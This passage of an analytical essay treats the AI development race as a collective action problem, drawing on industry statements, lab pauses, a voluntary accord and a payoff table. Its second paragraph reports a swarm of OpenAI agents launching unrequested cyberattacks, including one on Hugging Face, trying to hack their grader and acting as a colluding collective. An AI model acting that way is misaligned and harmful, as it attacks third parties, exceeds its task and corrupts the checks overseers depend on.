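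The framework is mainly a guide to what could go wrong. According to it, agents are only beginning to deal with each other across organisations, and there are gaps in the evidence on how they fail. An overloaded website is also far less serious than the ruin of a society.

One well-documented incident involved too much cooperation among agents. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task, including on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei described them as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. Amodei runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, but he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In Hammond's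 terms, the swarm's behaviour was closer to collusion than to miscoordination. Getting agents to cooperate therefore does not prevent harm if they cooperate on the wrong thing.

### A race that its leaders say is too fast

The companies that build the most capable AI models may have a collective action problem. In July 2026, employees of these companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatories. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down.

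In an essay that followed in September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. He thought coordination would let companies take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

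Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But endorsing a slower pace is easy, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI had endorsed the whole plan. Altman promised to admit evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right."

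Some companies have since slowed down without waiting for an agreement. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models while it worked on safety and security, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). On 30 November, it said it wanted common standards partly because the pause had hurt its competitive position. The same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building one, from November to January. He called the delay of at least six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

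Outsiders can't easily check such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article, objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date and that the company kept releasing products in the meantime. It accepted that there had probably been some delay, since Anthropic had mentioned one in a filing for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. The newsletter had dismissed Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, arguing that one of them never would.

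Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier in research on more capable successors. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If a company trained four such models a year, the waiting periods would add up to 56 days under Anthropic's rule and 360 days under a 90-day law. A company facing the longer wait would understandably want its rivals to face it too.

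The US government has so far relied on a voluntary accord with the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the reported commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. Still, the groundwater users near Los Angeles also began with a voluntary body that mainly shared information, and knowing more about each other might help these companies agree on limits later.

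### How beliefs about the danger change the game

Whether these companies are free riding, doubting each other or just disagreeing depends partly on how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose two AI companies can each race or go slowly. They earn 50 each if both race, and 45 each if both go slowly, because their products arrive later. If only one races, it earns 90 and the other earns 10. A catastrophe would cost each company 1,000. Its probability is 10% if both race, 8% if one does and 1% if neither does.

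The table shows what a company expects to gain if it believes those probabilities, or thinks they are all too high by the same factor.

| What the two companies do | Believes the stated danger | Thinks it half as likely | Thinks it a hundredth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 35 | 40 | 44.9 |
| It races and its rival goes slowly | 10 | 50 | 89.2 |
| It goes slowly and its rival races | −70 | −30 | 9.2 |
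| Both race | −50 | 0 | 49 |

A company that believes the stated danger is in a stag hunt. It will go slowly if it thinks its rival is more than about 44% likely to do the same, so evaluators who could confirm that the rival had slowed down might be enough. A company that thinks the danger is half as likely is in a prisoner's dilemma. It would like both to slow down, but it does better by racing no matter what its rival does, so a law or a penalty is needed to make it slow down. The company in the last column prefers the race to a joint slowdown, so it has no reason to want either remedy.

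Companies don't publish figures like these, but the remedies they ask for give some clue. Amodei's evaluators could verify that companies were keeping their promises, which mainly addresses doubt about whether rivals will keep them. He also argued that only a law could make every company comply, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so he evidently expects some free riding too. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that a company will sometimes accept a small disadvantage without any guarantee from its rivals, but not that it would accept a large one.

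### Does the race pass the four-part test?

No society has collapsed because of this race, and perhaps none will, so we can only ask whether the situation has the right form.

It is unclear whether a joint slowdown is feasible. According to the employees' letter, the world lacks the technical and governance tools for one. Companies might also need the government's permission. Olson's firms would all have gained by agreeing to produce less, but competition law usually forbids such agreements, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. These obstacles may be temporary, and the missing tools could still be developed if work on them starts early enough.

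The condition on preferences is the most doubtful. Presumably everyone involved wants to avoid catastrophe, but they disagree about whether a slowdown is the way to avoid it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, reported that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called Amodei's plan a very dangerous idea. He feared that nobody would control the regulators and that the largest companies would write the rules to keep others out. Others think pacing is too weak. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build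 powerful AI first.

If a company races to build AI because it thinks the danger is tiny, this is not a case of a society failing solely because it cannot organise collective action. If the company is wrong, its mistake would partly cause any disaster. If it is right, a slowdown would only delay the benefits of AI.

But competition may produce some of this disagreement. An executive whose company would lose billions by slowing down has a strong motive to doubt the danger. Selection could have the same effect even if everyone judged honestly. Suppose that the heads of five companies put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 30%, and that those who put it at 10% or more slow down and fall behind. The average estimate among the companies still at the front is then 3.5%, compared with 12.4% among the original five, although nobody has changed their mind. Scott Alexander described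 this process among his rats. If it is happening here, confidence among the leading companies is weak evidence that the race is safe. Rivalry can also bias a company towards seeing more danger, since one that is ahead may gain from rules that hold everyone in place.

The race comes closer to meeting the fourth condition, that no member could escape alone. A company that stopped building advanced AI would still live in the same world as whatever its rivals built. Countries may have more control. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. Chinese companies learn from American models and copy proven American methods, so they would have less to learn from if American companies slowed down. The article concludes that the United States could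 probably regulate alone and keep its lead.

If that is right, the American government is in a similar position to the Canadian minister who could have halved the cod quota. It could slow all the leading American companies at once, so their failure to agree wouldn't be enough to cause a disaster. We would also have to explain why the government didn't act. A slowdown in the United States alone would still only gain time, since China could continue to advance, though more slowly.

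### Whether it can be nobody's fault

The remaining condition is that no bad actor caused the collapse. Someone who harms others for gain counts as a bad actor only if they also break the group's rules, so an industry with few rules about how fast it may move can easily meet this condition. A company could seriously risk everyone's lives and still not count as a bad actor, because no law or agreement forbade it. Critics of the industry could reasonably object that calling this a collective action problem excuses such a company.

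Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but wrote that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. He also observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and doubted that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei likewise wrote that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. Amodei also argued, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law.

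Companies also help create the pressure they complain about. Anthropic's strategy is to build leading models carefully, so that rivals copy its safety practices. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objected that the strategy makes other companies race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He thought the harm outweighed the benefit because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

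This kind of responsibility is consistent with Critch's stories. He attributed the ruin both to competitive pressure and to the combined work of many agents, each of which played a significant part, and he thought the two descriptions were compatible. So one can accept that competition drives the race and still ask what each company did about it. At the dyke, a household that stays home because it doubts its neighbours has a better excuse than one that takes away the bell. Similarly, a company that races while supporting a law that would slow every company, including itself, is less to blame than one that races and lobbies against the law.
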